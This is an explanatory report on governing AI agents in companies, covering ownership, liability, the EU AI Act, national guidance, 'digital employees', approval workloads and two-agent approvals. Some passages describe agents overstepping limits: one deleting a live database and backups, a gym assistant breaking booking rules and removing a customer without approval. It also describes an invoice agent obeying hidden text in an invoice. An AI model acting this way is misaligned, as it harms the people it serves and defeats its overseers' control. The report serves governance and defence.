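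When an agent can do serious, irreversible damage before the company can stop it, limits set beforehand are the only protection. A company can look for such cases by asking what is the most damage each agent could do with a single call. For the invoice agent, it is a payment of just under $5,000, which Alice's company would survive. For the agent at PocketOS, it was the loss of the live database and its backups.

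## Who answers for what an agent does

Limits and kill switches reduce the damage an agent can do, but somebody still has to deal with whatever damage remains. Suppose copy 7 of the invoice agent misreads an invoice for $4,300 and pays $4,800. Anyone who asks who is responsible could be asking four different things:

| Question | What it means | Answer for the overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | Whose action led to the outcome | Copy 7, which misread the amount |
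| Who could have prevented it? | Who had the knowledge and the power to change the outcome | Whoever let the payment system accept an amount that differed from the purchase order |
| Who answers for it? | Who has to explain it inside the company and put it right | The agent's owner |
| Who is liable? | Who has to pay, or face a penalty, under the law | Probably the supplier, which should return the $500, but the company loses the money if it cannot recover it |

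A complete log can usually settle the first question but not the second, because it records what happened and not what people decided against. If an engineer proposed in March to check amounts against purchase orders, and the finance director refused to pay for it, the evidence is in an email. The answer to the third question depends on the company's rules, and the answer to the fourth depends on contracts and the law, which can make a company pay for something it could not have prevented.

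When several agents share a job, even the cause of an error can be unclear. ASD gives the example of a payment error after separate agents planned the work, retrieved the information and carried out the task, each keeping its records in a different place. Better logs would show every step, but an error can come from two agents' mistakes that would each have been harmless alone. If one agent drops the currency from an invoice in Swiss francs and the next assumes dollars, it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the error.

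### What an owner must know and be able to do

Companies usually settle the third question by requiring every agent to have a named owner. Bradshaw's reason for this requirement is that an agent, unlike a person, cannot accept a policy briefing or be disciplined. The SOC can also telephone the owner at night.

Bradshaw wants the owner to accept the agent's risks explicitly. To do so sensibly, the owner of the invoice agent has to know what it is for, what permissions it has, which model it runs on, how much one bad call could cost, and what happens to unpaid invoices if it stops. ASD sets a higher standard and says organisations should use only components that the owner "fully understands". Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a literal reading would rule out every agent. It would be more practical to require the owner to understand what the agent could do to the company's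 systems if its model produced the worst possible output.

The owner also needs the power to narrow the agent's permissions, pause it, refuse a new model and get an engineer's time for repairs. Alice would be a poor owner because she controls neither the permissions nor the budget. The head of accounts payable is a better choice.

Owners also need time to review their agents. If a proper review takes two hours per agent each quarter, somebody who owns 40 agents will spend 80 hours on reviews, or two full working weeks. If a company assigns 200 agents to one manager, its register will list an owner for each agent, but that manager will have too little time to review them all properly.

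Few people have both the business authority and the technical knowledge, so companies often divide the work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the accounting firm PwC does this for a system that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the system is suitable and properly overseen. A risk team advises on controls, the developers build and monitor the system, and the users check each draft. This division depends heavily on the users' checks. Most of the invoice agent's payments go out without anyone reading them first, so its owner and developers have to take on more responsibility.

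### When the owner leaves

If the head of accounts payable resigns, the register will list an owner who no longer works at the company. A strict rule that no agent may run without an owner would stop about 400 payments an hour as soon as the personnel department closed that person's account. A company can avoid this by naming a deputy in advance, who takes over at once for a limited period, say 14 days. If nobody has agreed to become the owner by then, the agent loses its permission to make payments.

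An agent's new owner should have to accept the role after seeing the agent's permissions and recent incidents. If the company automatically transfers the agent to whoever fills the previous owner's job, that person may first hear of the agent when something goes wrong.

When an owner is promoted or moves to another department, the change can be harder to notice than a resignation. The owner still has a working account and telephone number, so an automatic check of the register finds nothing wrong. Asking every owner twice a year to confirm that they still hold the role would catch most of these cases.

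IMDA's framework is looser about ownership. It recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A department can still own the agent after an employee leaves, but each person in it can assume that somebody else is watching. A supervising agent cannot be held accountable, so the company would have to trace the chain of supervision up to a person.

### The moral crumple zone

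*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. In Elish's account, that blame protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash on pilot error alone leaves out that automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

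Alice could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the company requires her to approve every payment. The ten copies of the agent make 400 payments an hour, which gives her nine seconds for each, but a proper check takes about 30. She will approve some bad payments, and the log will show her name beside each of them. The company can then truthfully say that a human approved the fraud, even though no human could have checked the payments properly in that time.

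IMDA suggests two measures of whether human oversight is working: how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything, but it may also mean that few actions are wrong. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.1% of payments. A company would learn more by occasionally inserting a payment it knows to be wrong and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer often misses these payments, the company should first check whether the workload is too heavy, so that the test doesn't become another way to blame Alice.

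Naming an owner can have the same effect at a higher level. If the owner is the head of accounts payable, who asks for a purchase-order check that the finance director refuses to fund, the owner should not be blamed for the next payment made without an order. A written record of the request and the refusal would move responsibility to the finance director. But an owner who knew about the weakness and told nobody is still at fault, because reporting it needed no budget.

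### A wrong payment, an ignored alert and a wrongful stop

Consider three events at Alice's company:

- **Wrong payment:** Copy 7 obeys hidden text in an invoice and pays $4,800 for goods nobody ordered.
- **Ignored alert:** The SOC has no automatic pause, and an analyst closes a correct alert about copy 7 without reading it. The copy makes another 120 payments over the next three hours.
- **Wrongful stop:** A new model sets off false alarms on the last working day of the month. The SOC stops all ten copies, and 300 suppliers receive their money late.

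A fair division of responsibility might look like this:

| Party | Wrong payment | Ignored alert | Wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Her own instructions, but not text she never saw | Nothing, unless she noticed the payments and kept quiet | Nothing |
| Owner | Letting the agent pay without a matching order | Telling the SOC what normal work looks like | Warning the SOC about the new model and arranging another way to pay |
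| SOC | A missing rule, if it knew of the danger | How it handled the alert | Whether the evidence justified stopping all ten |
| Employer | The loss, and the budget for controls | The loss, and whether the SOC had enough analysts | Any late fees it owes to suppliers |
| Software supplier | Protections it promised that did not work | An alert that arrived late or lacked essential details | A stop function that halted more than it should have |
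| Model developer | False claims about the model's resistance to hidden commands | Usually nothing | A change to the model without the notice it had promised |

If the ignored alert followed a hundred false alarms, whoever set the alarm threshold and the number of staff made the analyst's mistake likely. The analyst should still explain why she closed the alert, and her manager should explain why she had so many. If the manager had asked for more staff or better software and the company had refused, the senior managers who refused should explain why.

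The wrongful stop may be nobody's fault. A short pause can be justified even when only 1% of alerts are right, so most pauses will turn out to be mistakes even if the SOC decides well. If the company reprimands the SOC for every mistaken pause, the SOC will soon stop pausing agents at all. The company should judge each decision by what the analyst knew at the time. On that basis, pausing the agent would have been easy to defend, but stopping all ten copies at the end of the month needed much stronger evidence. A phone call to the owner would have revealed the new model.

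Contracts largely determine how much the software supplier and the model developer pay, as Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* points out. IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance and data protection in these contracts, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. If a contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $20,000, a company that loses $2 million will recover little of that from the supplier.

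The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a December 2025 workshop whose participants saw value in deciding responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability. Under strict liability, a party pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Ordinary negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, which is difficult to determine when an agent chose a route that nobody expected. The participants also noted that platforms will restrict what agents can do and demand strict identification if they bear the liability, while customers who bear it will be slow to use agents.

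Strict liability would make claims simpler for people outside the company, who rarely have access to its logs. It would be a crude way to divide losses between a company and its suppliers, because a developer that pays for every loss has to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

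In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

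The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information rather than taking an action. The reasoning still matters for companies that give agents their own identities. A separate identity does not make an agent a legal person with money to pay a claim. A company that tells a supplier "our agent did it, not us" would be making the same argument as Air Canada.

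A company is not necessarily bound by everything its agent does. If the invoice agent wrongly confirms a higher price by email, an honest supplier may have a good argument that it relied on the message, but a supplier that used hidden text to get the confirmation has a very weak one.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of recruitment software that employers had used to screen him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the discrimination case proceed on the theory that the software company had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The ruling was preliminary, but it shows that a software supplier may face claims directly from the people its product affects. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that used customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

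According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an Australian gym customer's AI assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo this.

The assistant caused the problem, but several parties might have prevented it. The gym could have enforced its booking rules in the system itself, the assistant's maker could have restricted its actions, and the user could have checked each step. Nobody owned the agent in the sense a company would use. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to keep a human involved. Limiting agents to such tasks would not have helped much here, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk.

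### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, whether or not they are agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore probably high-risk, while the invoice agent probably isn't, since it only pays suppliers.

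Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it at work. A company that builds its own recruitment agent can be both.

Human oversight has to be possible by design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

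- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

A button that simply switched off the cooling agent at the chemical plant would not meet the last condition.

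Deployers have duties of their own, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out:

| Paragraph | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| 26(1) | Take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to its instructions |
| 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(5) | Monitor the system. If normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Report serious incidents immediately |
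| 26(6) | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

Paragraph 26(2) partly addresses Elish's problem in law. An employer that makes a junior recruiter responsible for an agent she cannot override has not given her the necessary authority. The paragraph doesn't mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

The duty to suspend covers risks to matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent that only loses its owner's money would not normally trigger it. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so if a vendor runs the recruitment agent on its own servers, the employer should use the contract to obtain the records. The six-month retention period is a minimum, and a rejected applicant may complain after it ends.

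None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Older systems get a further exemption. If an employer starts using a recruitment agent in November 2027, these duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after the December date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant change, but there is a good case that it should, because the agent may then treat applicants differently even if the rest of its software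 is the same.

### Guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, describes it as guidance. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Five Eyes agencies released theirs on 1 May, according to CISA (2026). The two agree on a good deal but differ on how much to trust agents:

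| Subject | Singapore | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The organisation and the people overseeing the agent remain accountable, with duties divided among leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Policies should define legal accountability and who owns the risk |
| Identity | Unique, and tied to a supervising agent, a user or a department | Unique, with its own keys, and refused access if it is not in the register |
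| Human approval | At important points, such as irreversible actions | Before high-impact actions, with designers or operators deciding which ones count |
| Stopping | Ways to take a faulty agent offline, and refusal of actions when no supervisor responds | Interruption during a task, and a default of stopping and asking a person when uncertain |
| Suitable work | Depends on the risk that remains after controls | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |

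On the Five Eyes' advice, Alice's company should probably not let an agent pay invoices at all, because the work involves money and suppliers' bank details. Singapore's approach would allow it with suitable limits. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests itself and needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

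That is more useful to a company that has already decided to use agents, but the cautious advice is better for one that cannot yet trace or stop them.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments. If Alice had to approve all 400 payments an hour, she could again be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching. But the framework also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. If that amount were $3,000 and a tenth of the payments exceeded it, somebody would have to check only 40 an hour.

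Neither document is binding, nor are the practices for rogue agents that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October. ASD's guidance includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. Such documents can still have legal effects, because a customer can write them into a contract, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask why it ignored well-known advice. A company that gives its agents broad access and has no way to stop them would struggle to answer.

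## Managing human and digital labour together

Once a company's agents have accounts and owners, it is a short step to managing them as staff. Digital labour is work that agents do and that an organisation manages as part of its workforce. (Sociologists use the same phrase for people's work on online platforms, which is a different subject.)

Digital labour exists at the American bank BNY, where AI agents have logins and human managers, and do work that clerks did until recently. Bousquette notes in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* that BNY calls them "digital workers", while other banks may call them AI agents.

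The term is also a sales pitch. Workday sells software for managing personnel and finance, so it has an obvious interest in persuading customers that agents are personnel. According to Constellation Research's *Workday aims to be system of record for AI agents, digital labor*, Workday argued that a register of agents was a natural extension of its business because more than 10,500 organisations already used it as their system of record. Cloud Wars quotes Workday's product chief, David Somers, as warning that companies that don't embrace managing the combined workforce "will fall behind".

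### The argument from employees to agents

Without the marketing, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents do work that employees used to do.
2. Companies govern employees through hiring checks, role-based access, supervision and dismissal.
3. Companies should therefore govern agents in the same way.

Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* that defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation help leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines, and make agents easier for staff to accept.

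The conclusion depends on a further assumption, that these controls work on agents for the same reasons they work on people. They work on an employee because she is one person, works at a speed her manager can follow, wants to keep her job, and behaves much the same from day to day, none of which is reliably true of an agent.

Agents often take over a task rather than an employee's whole job. BNY's first payments agent, for example, had to work out whether "York" in an address meant a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. A clerk who did this task also knew which colleague to ask when the address made no sense.

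**Hiring checks** can be more thorough for agents than for people. Alice's company can test the invoice agent on 10,000 of last month's invoices before giving it access to any money, which is far more work than it could ask of a job applicant. One test covers all ten copies of the agent, but any flaw it misses will also be in all ten, whereas ten clerks would make different mistakes. A model update can change how the agent behaves while its identity stays the same, so the company has to repeat the test after each update.

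**Role-based access** carries over well to agents because permissions can be tied to a job, regardless of who does it. But companies often give people more access than they need and rely on their discretion. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company and could receive the same access as a human colleague. One employee had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues that she couldn't wait to show them. The agent promptly posted the link. It had permission to read the file, but a human colleague would probably have understood that the poster wasn't ready. An agent should therefore start with narrower permissions than the person whose work it takes over.

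Managers can **supervise** agents by checking samples of their work and setting limits, but they can't review everything. The ten copies of the invoice agent make 432,000 calls a day, and reading every log entry at two seconds each would occupy 30 people full time. An agent also needs a clear line of command, which the one in the study lacked. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

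**Dismissal** is the weakest part of the analogy between agents and employees. When a company dismisses a clerk for fraud, she loses her access and her colleagues are warned against doing the same. Stopping an agent ends its access but does not deter other agents, and if staff start a new copy with the same model and instructions, they have in effect reinstated the agent they stopped. Threatening an agent with punishment in its instructions might change its output, but the agent has no wages or reputation to lose.

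Companies can remove an agent's access when its role ends in almost the same way as they do for employees, by applying their existing procedure for leavers on the day the agent's project closes. They can also put agents on probation. Qadri and colleagues found that participants wanted an agent to earn its autonomy gradually, and a company can widen an agent's permissions as its record improves, provided that it restarts the probation after a major model change.

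### How the word "employee" affects the people who check

Treating an agent as a colleague may change how carefully people review its work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested this on 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told one group that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, another that a human colleague called Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

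In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was treated as an "employee". The share of responsibility managers took themselves fell by nine percentage points, and the share they gave to the AI rose by eight.

These results are less certain than their summary suggests. Krass reports that across the full sample the differences were generally too small to be statistically significant. The large effect appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. They monitored Alex-3's work 16% less intensively than the unnamed tool's. If about a quarter of the study's 813 reliable responses came from such organisations, each of the three groups had fewer than 70 of these managers, and the difference could easily be chance. Alternatively, the effect may take time to develop, since these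 managers had worked with "AI employees" before.

The practice is common enough to justify another, larger test. In the same survey, 31% of managers said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on its organisation charts. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, doesn't object to the practice itself but says companies should expect the change in behaviour and manage it.

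Rogelberg also reports that participants who reviewed work labelled as an AI employee's were no keener to adopt AI, and were more worried that it would replace them. Fuller may still be right about roles and evaluation, because a company can give software a role and evaluate its work without giving it a human name.

### BNY, Workday and Lattice

In 2025, BNY had dozens of digital employees built from two designs, one that cleaned up code and one that validated payment instructions. Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* reports that they had their own logins and direct managers, and that each copy worked in a narrow team to limit the information it could reach. By October, BNY had more than 100, with email addresses and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025).

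The number has since grown slowly. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 digital employees in February alongside about 48,100 people, or one for every 359. A Microsoft case study published in May put the figure at nearly 140. Each has an employee number and a supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. But each is also a "super agent" made of several agents, so the count shows how many roles BNY has filled, not how much software is running.

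BNY's head of talent is developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to decide whether a task needs an employee, a contractor or an agent. It will also handle onboarding, scorecards and retirement. Microsoft reports that payment checks now take less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud services, so it has an incentive to choose flattering figures, and it does not report an error rate.

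The performance reviews make sense as measurement, though they sound absurd if they are supposed to motivate the agent. BNY's supervisors watch a dashboard of volumes, delays, missed transactions and rejected work, which is how a careful company would monitor any important system. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) adds that brokerage regulators want agents' decisions on record, so banks would need much of this information anyway.

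BNY says that AI will not reduce its headcount, but it expects its workforce to change from a pyramid into a diamond, with fewer people in routine processing and more in analysis. BNY could make this change without cutting its total headcount, but it would have fewer entry-level jobs.

Workday's *The Agentic Wave* set out a plan for a central register of a company's agents, whoever had built them. The resulting product is now on general sale, and more than 65 partners are connecting their agents to it. Workday describes agents in the register as "governed like employees". Staff can register, configure, activate and deactivate agents, see who owns them and track what they cost. Most of these functions are useful whether or not anyone thinks of an agent as a worker. Workday's announcement is not careful with its statistics, stating near the beginning that 82% of organisations are expanding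 their use of agents and near the end that 82% already use them.

Lattice, which makes software for managing employees' performance, tried something similar earlier. On 9 July 2024, its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way* (Franklin, 2024) that digital workers would get "official employee records", with goals, training, access to systems and a manager. SHRM, a professional body for human resources, reports a backlash from people in HR and technology. By 12 July, Lattice had added a note that it would not pursue digital workers in the product.

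Franklin later told HR Brew (2024) that the public had misunderstood, and that the agents would have had a separate type of record, in a different colour from people's, to show who was responsible for overseeing them. If so, the useful part of the plan was an ordinary agent register, which failed because Lattice announced it as a hiring programme.

Lattice hasn't returned to the idea. Its *January 2026 Product Updates* (2026) advertises an agent that answers managers' questions about goals and headcount, and Franklin told a conference this year that "People aren't tokens", according to HR Tech Feed's *Lattice Announces new solutions including Lattice MCP*. But a rival, isolved, now sells something close to what Lattice dropped, a product that gives each agent a manager, a performance record and a route for escalating problems, according to Kihlström's *isolved Places AI Agents on the Org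 Chart Alongside People* (2026).

### Two hundred agents, a thousand approvals

Suppose a department has 200 agents, and each asks for a person's approval five times a day:

200 × 5 = 1,000 approvals a day

At one minute each, that is 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The time per approval makes a large difference:

| Time for each approval | Work a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | 1 |
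| 1 minute | 16.7 hours | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 10 |

A payment check used to take BNY's staff about five minutes, so the bottom row is realistic for work that needs real thought. Few managers can spend all day on approvals. One who sets aside two hours can give 120 one-minute approvals, enough for 24 agents, so the department would need eight or nine such managers.

Reviewers may also pass requests on to someone else. In Wiles's experiment, 98% of the control group asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. If 98% of the 1,000 approvals went to a second person for another minute, total review time would rise to 33 hours. Ordinary requests would lead to fewer second reviews than the experiment's documents, which had errors planted in them, but the result suggests that a company should make reviewers justify asking for a second review.

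Consent fatigue is more likely. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals with a stolen password send login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". If the department's reviewers reach that point, the log will still show 1,000 human approvals a day, but hardly any of them will be real decisions.

NIST mentions one remedy, a "flight plan" that a person approves before the agent starts. If each of the 200 agents submitted one plan a day and a manager took two minutes to review it, the work would fall to 6 hours and 40 minutes, which one person could do. This helps only if other software blocks any action outside the plan, because the agent may read a malicious invoice after the manager has approved the plan. Plans work best for predictable tasks. If an agent has to change course every few minutes, the company would do better to tighten the limits on what the agent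 can do alone and let it work within them without asking.

### Whether two agents can be two approvers

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. This is a form of separation of duties, the rule that nobody should control every step of a sensitive process. The rule comes from accounting, and NIST's catalogue of security controls includes it. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers cites an arrangement in financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper also reports the objection that, although a person can't approve her own request, agents can do the equivalent by passing requests to each other.

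Software can easily check that two approvers have different names. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents agents may rely on, does not publish a document if its author is also its approver. If a payment system used the same rule, copy 3 and copy 7 of the invoice agent could act as author and approver because each has its own identity. But they share a model and system prompt, so hidden text that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

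The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that one approver misses a bad payment, and ρ the correlation between two approvers' errors. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two approvers each miss 5% of bad payments and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of bad payments get past both. If they always make the same errors, 5% get past both, and the second approver adds nothing.

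Real models fall in between. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models judging the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. At that level, two approvers would both miss about 1.4% of bad payments, nearly six times as many as two independent approvers would. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers made the judgements more accurate, but the remaining errors were at least as correlated.

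Using models from different developers only partly prevents shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Multiple-choice questions differ from invoices, so a company should measure how often its models make the same mistakes on its own payments.

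Human approvers share errors too, especially if the same person trained them. But the two-person rule also guards against dishonesty, and two agents do this less well than two people. An administrator who can edit both agents' system prompts controls both approvals, so one corrupt employee can defeat the rule. The same problem arises if Alice's agent prepares a payment on her authority and Alice then approves it, because only Alice is responsible for the payment even though the log lists two names.

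Two copies of one agent should count as one approver. For small payments, an agent that runs on a different model and has a different administrator is a worthwhile extra check. It is more valuable if it works from the purchase order and the delivery record and never sees the invoice text. Where a rule requires two people to approve a payment, at least one approval should come from a person who neither prepared the payment nor gave the agent its authority. If the rule is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, both approvals should come from people.

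### Who does the work when the agents stop

A kill switch that halts all ten copies of the invoice agent stops 400 payments an hour. If a person needs five minutes for each, keeping up by hand would take about 33 clerks. Alice's company bought the agent to avoid employing that many, and the company can't find them on the last afternoon of the month.

The organisation can decide which payments cannot wait before the agent is shut down. The agent handles about 10,000 invoices a day. If 5% are urgent, because a small supplier depends on the money or a late fee is about to fall due, people have to pay 500. That is about 42 hours of work, which five or six trained employees could do in a day. The other invoices can wait until the agent is running again.

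A standby agent is cheaper, but it has to differ from the one that failed. If the fault came with a new model, an agent on another model could take over, and BNY's internal platform is designed to work with different models. But the standby needs its own tests, and it won't help if a malicious invoice works on both agents. Older automation is an alternative for the simplest cases, but it can be hard to maintain. Before BNY used agents, it ran scripted bots in its payments team, and their upkeep took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs.

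People lose skills they no longer use. The pilots of Air France 447, for example, had little practice at flying by hand. BNY's former payment repairers now analyse data quality and help to test new tools. They could probably go back to repairing payments tomorrow, but in five years many will have left, and if the bank has hired few beginners, nobody will have learned the work from them.

Managing people and agents together is most useful when an agent is switched off and people have to take over its work. The agent's owner knows which work will stop, and HR knows who has done it before, who is on holiday and whose contracts allow overtime. The owner should work with HR to list who can take over and to hold a rehearsal, perhaps two hours a quarter in which people process real invoices without the agent. The rehearsal lowers productivity slightly, but a department that can never spare the two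 hours has probably become too dependent on its agents.

### Judging Alice by her agent's logs

The logs that let a company trace an agent also reveal a lot about the people who work with it. Workday advertises that its register shows who uses which agents and how. At BNY, supervisors studying the payments agent's results noticed that reviewers were sending back some of its work out of habit, although it wasn't wrong.

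An employer has legitimate reasons to look at an agent's log. If somebody told the agent to pay a fake supplier, the log may be the only evidence. If Alice approved 400 payments in ten minutes, her manager needs to know that nobody checked them.

Most log entries record what the agent did, which is a reason not to use them to rate Alice. Managers in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of agents that stand in for managers, feared that such an agent would drift from what they wanted, because nobody can put a lifetime of experience into a database. Alice could fairly make the same complaint. If her agent handles the foreign suppliers, it may make twice as many errors as a colleague's, and she would rank lower on error counts because she was given harder work. Even the 400 hurried approvals may show only that she had more work than anyone could handle.

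Monitoring also changes what people do. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, some teams moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where the agent couldn't read them. If staff expect the logs to appear in their appraisals, they have a reason to do difficult work without the agent, which makes both the appraisal and the security record less accurate.

A fair rule would let the employer use Alice's own instructions, approvals and ignored warnings when investigating a specific incident, and would let her see the record and respond to it. It would keep the agent's error rate out of her appraisal unless she controls the agent's design. Whether an employer may legally go further depends on the country.

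### What say employees have

The teams that Qadri and colleagues studied had unusual control over their AI agent. Every member signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined. They could block its private messages and hide a message or document from it with the tag "#NoAgent". The researchers concluded that forced adoption makes people less willing to use an agent. They interviewed only 17 people, 11 of them software engineers, so the finding may not hold in an accounts department.

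Individual consent also has limits. It suits an agent that reads a team's conversations, but one clerk can hardly have a veto over how the company pays its invoices. And an employee whose nine colleagues have already consented isn't entirely free to refuse.

Workers who can't bargain individually may be able to do so through representatives. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Systems that evaluate employees' performance are generally high-risk, so software that scored Alice from her agent's logs would probably count, but a manager who read the logs himself would not trigger the duty. A duty to inform people is also much weaker than a duty to ask them. German law goes further by giving works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical systems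 that can monitor staff. Agent logs that name Alice would normally fall under that right. In the United States, employees without a union usually have no comparable right.

Employers may reply that negotiation delays security measures that everyone needs. That is a reasonable argument for logging an agent's payments immediately, but using the logs in appraisals can wait for an agreement.

### HR, IT or security

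Three departments have a case for running the agent register. Human resources already manages roles, reporting lines and leavers. In Computer Weekly's *Workday UK head Dan Pell Managing AI agents requires system of record*, Workday's UK head, Dan Pell, argues for extending this to agents. He says an agent's profile should determine what it may access, as an employee's does. BNY's talent department has taken on part of this work.

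The objection to HR managing AI agents is that it may lack the technical knowledge. Human Resources Director's *HR owns AI governance now. Which LLM is good at what?* (2026) warns that HR is being given responsibility for tools that it sometimes doesn't fully understand. A personnel officer can record that the invoice agent reports to the head of accounts payable, but probably can't judge whether its token should last five minutes or an hour. Even Workday's product is also for IT leaders, since ITPro's *Workday wants to make it easier to manage AI agents* presents it as a way for them to control access and compliance.

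The security operations centre needs the register most urgently, because its analysts must be able to find an agent's owner at any hour. But if it also approved agents and set their permissions, it would be monitoring its own decisions.

The department best placed to run the agent register is the one that can make registration unavoidable. The identity team, usually part of IT, can refuse a credential to any agent that isn't in the register. HR can do the same only if its software also controls access. Workday, an HR software company, sells a gateway that controls access for the agents connected to it, but an agent that calls the payment system directly with an API key bypasses it.

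IT should keep the register of AI agents, and other departments should supply information for it. Each agent's business owner records its purpose, and HR reports when an owner resigns or changes jobs. The security operations centre can read every entry and pause any agent, but needs another department's approval to widen an agent's permissions. In a firm of 20 people, one person may do all of this, and an outside accountant could then check the register once a year, along with the list of people who can sign cheques.
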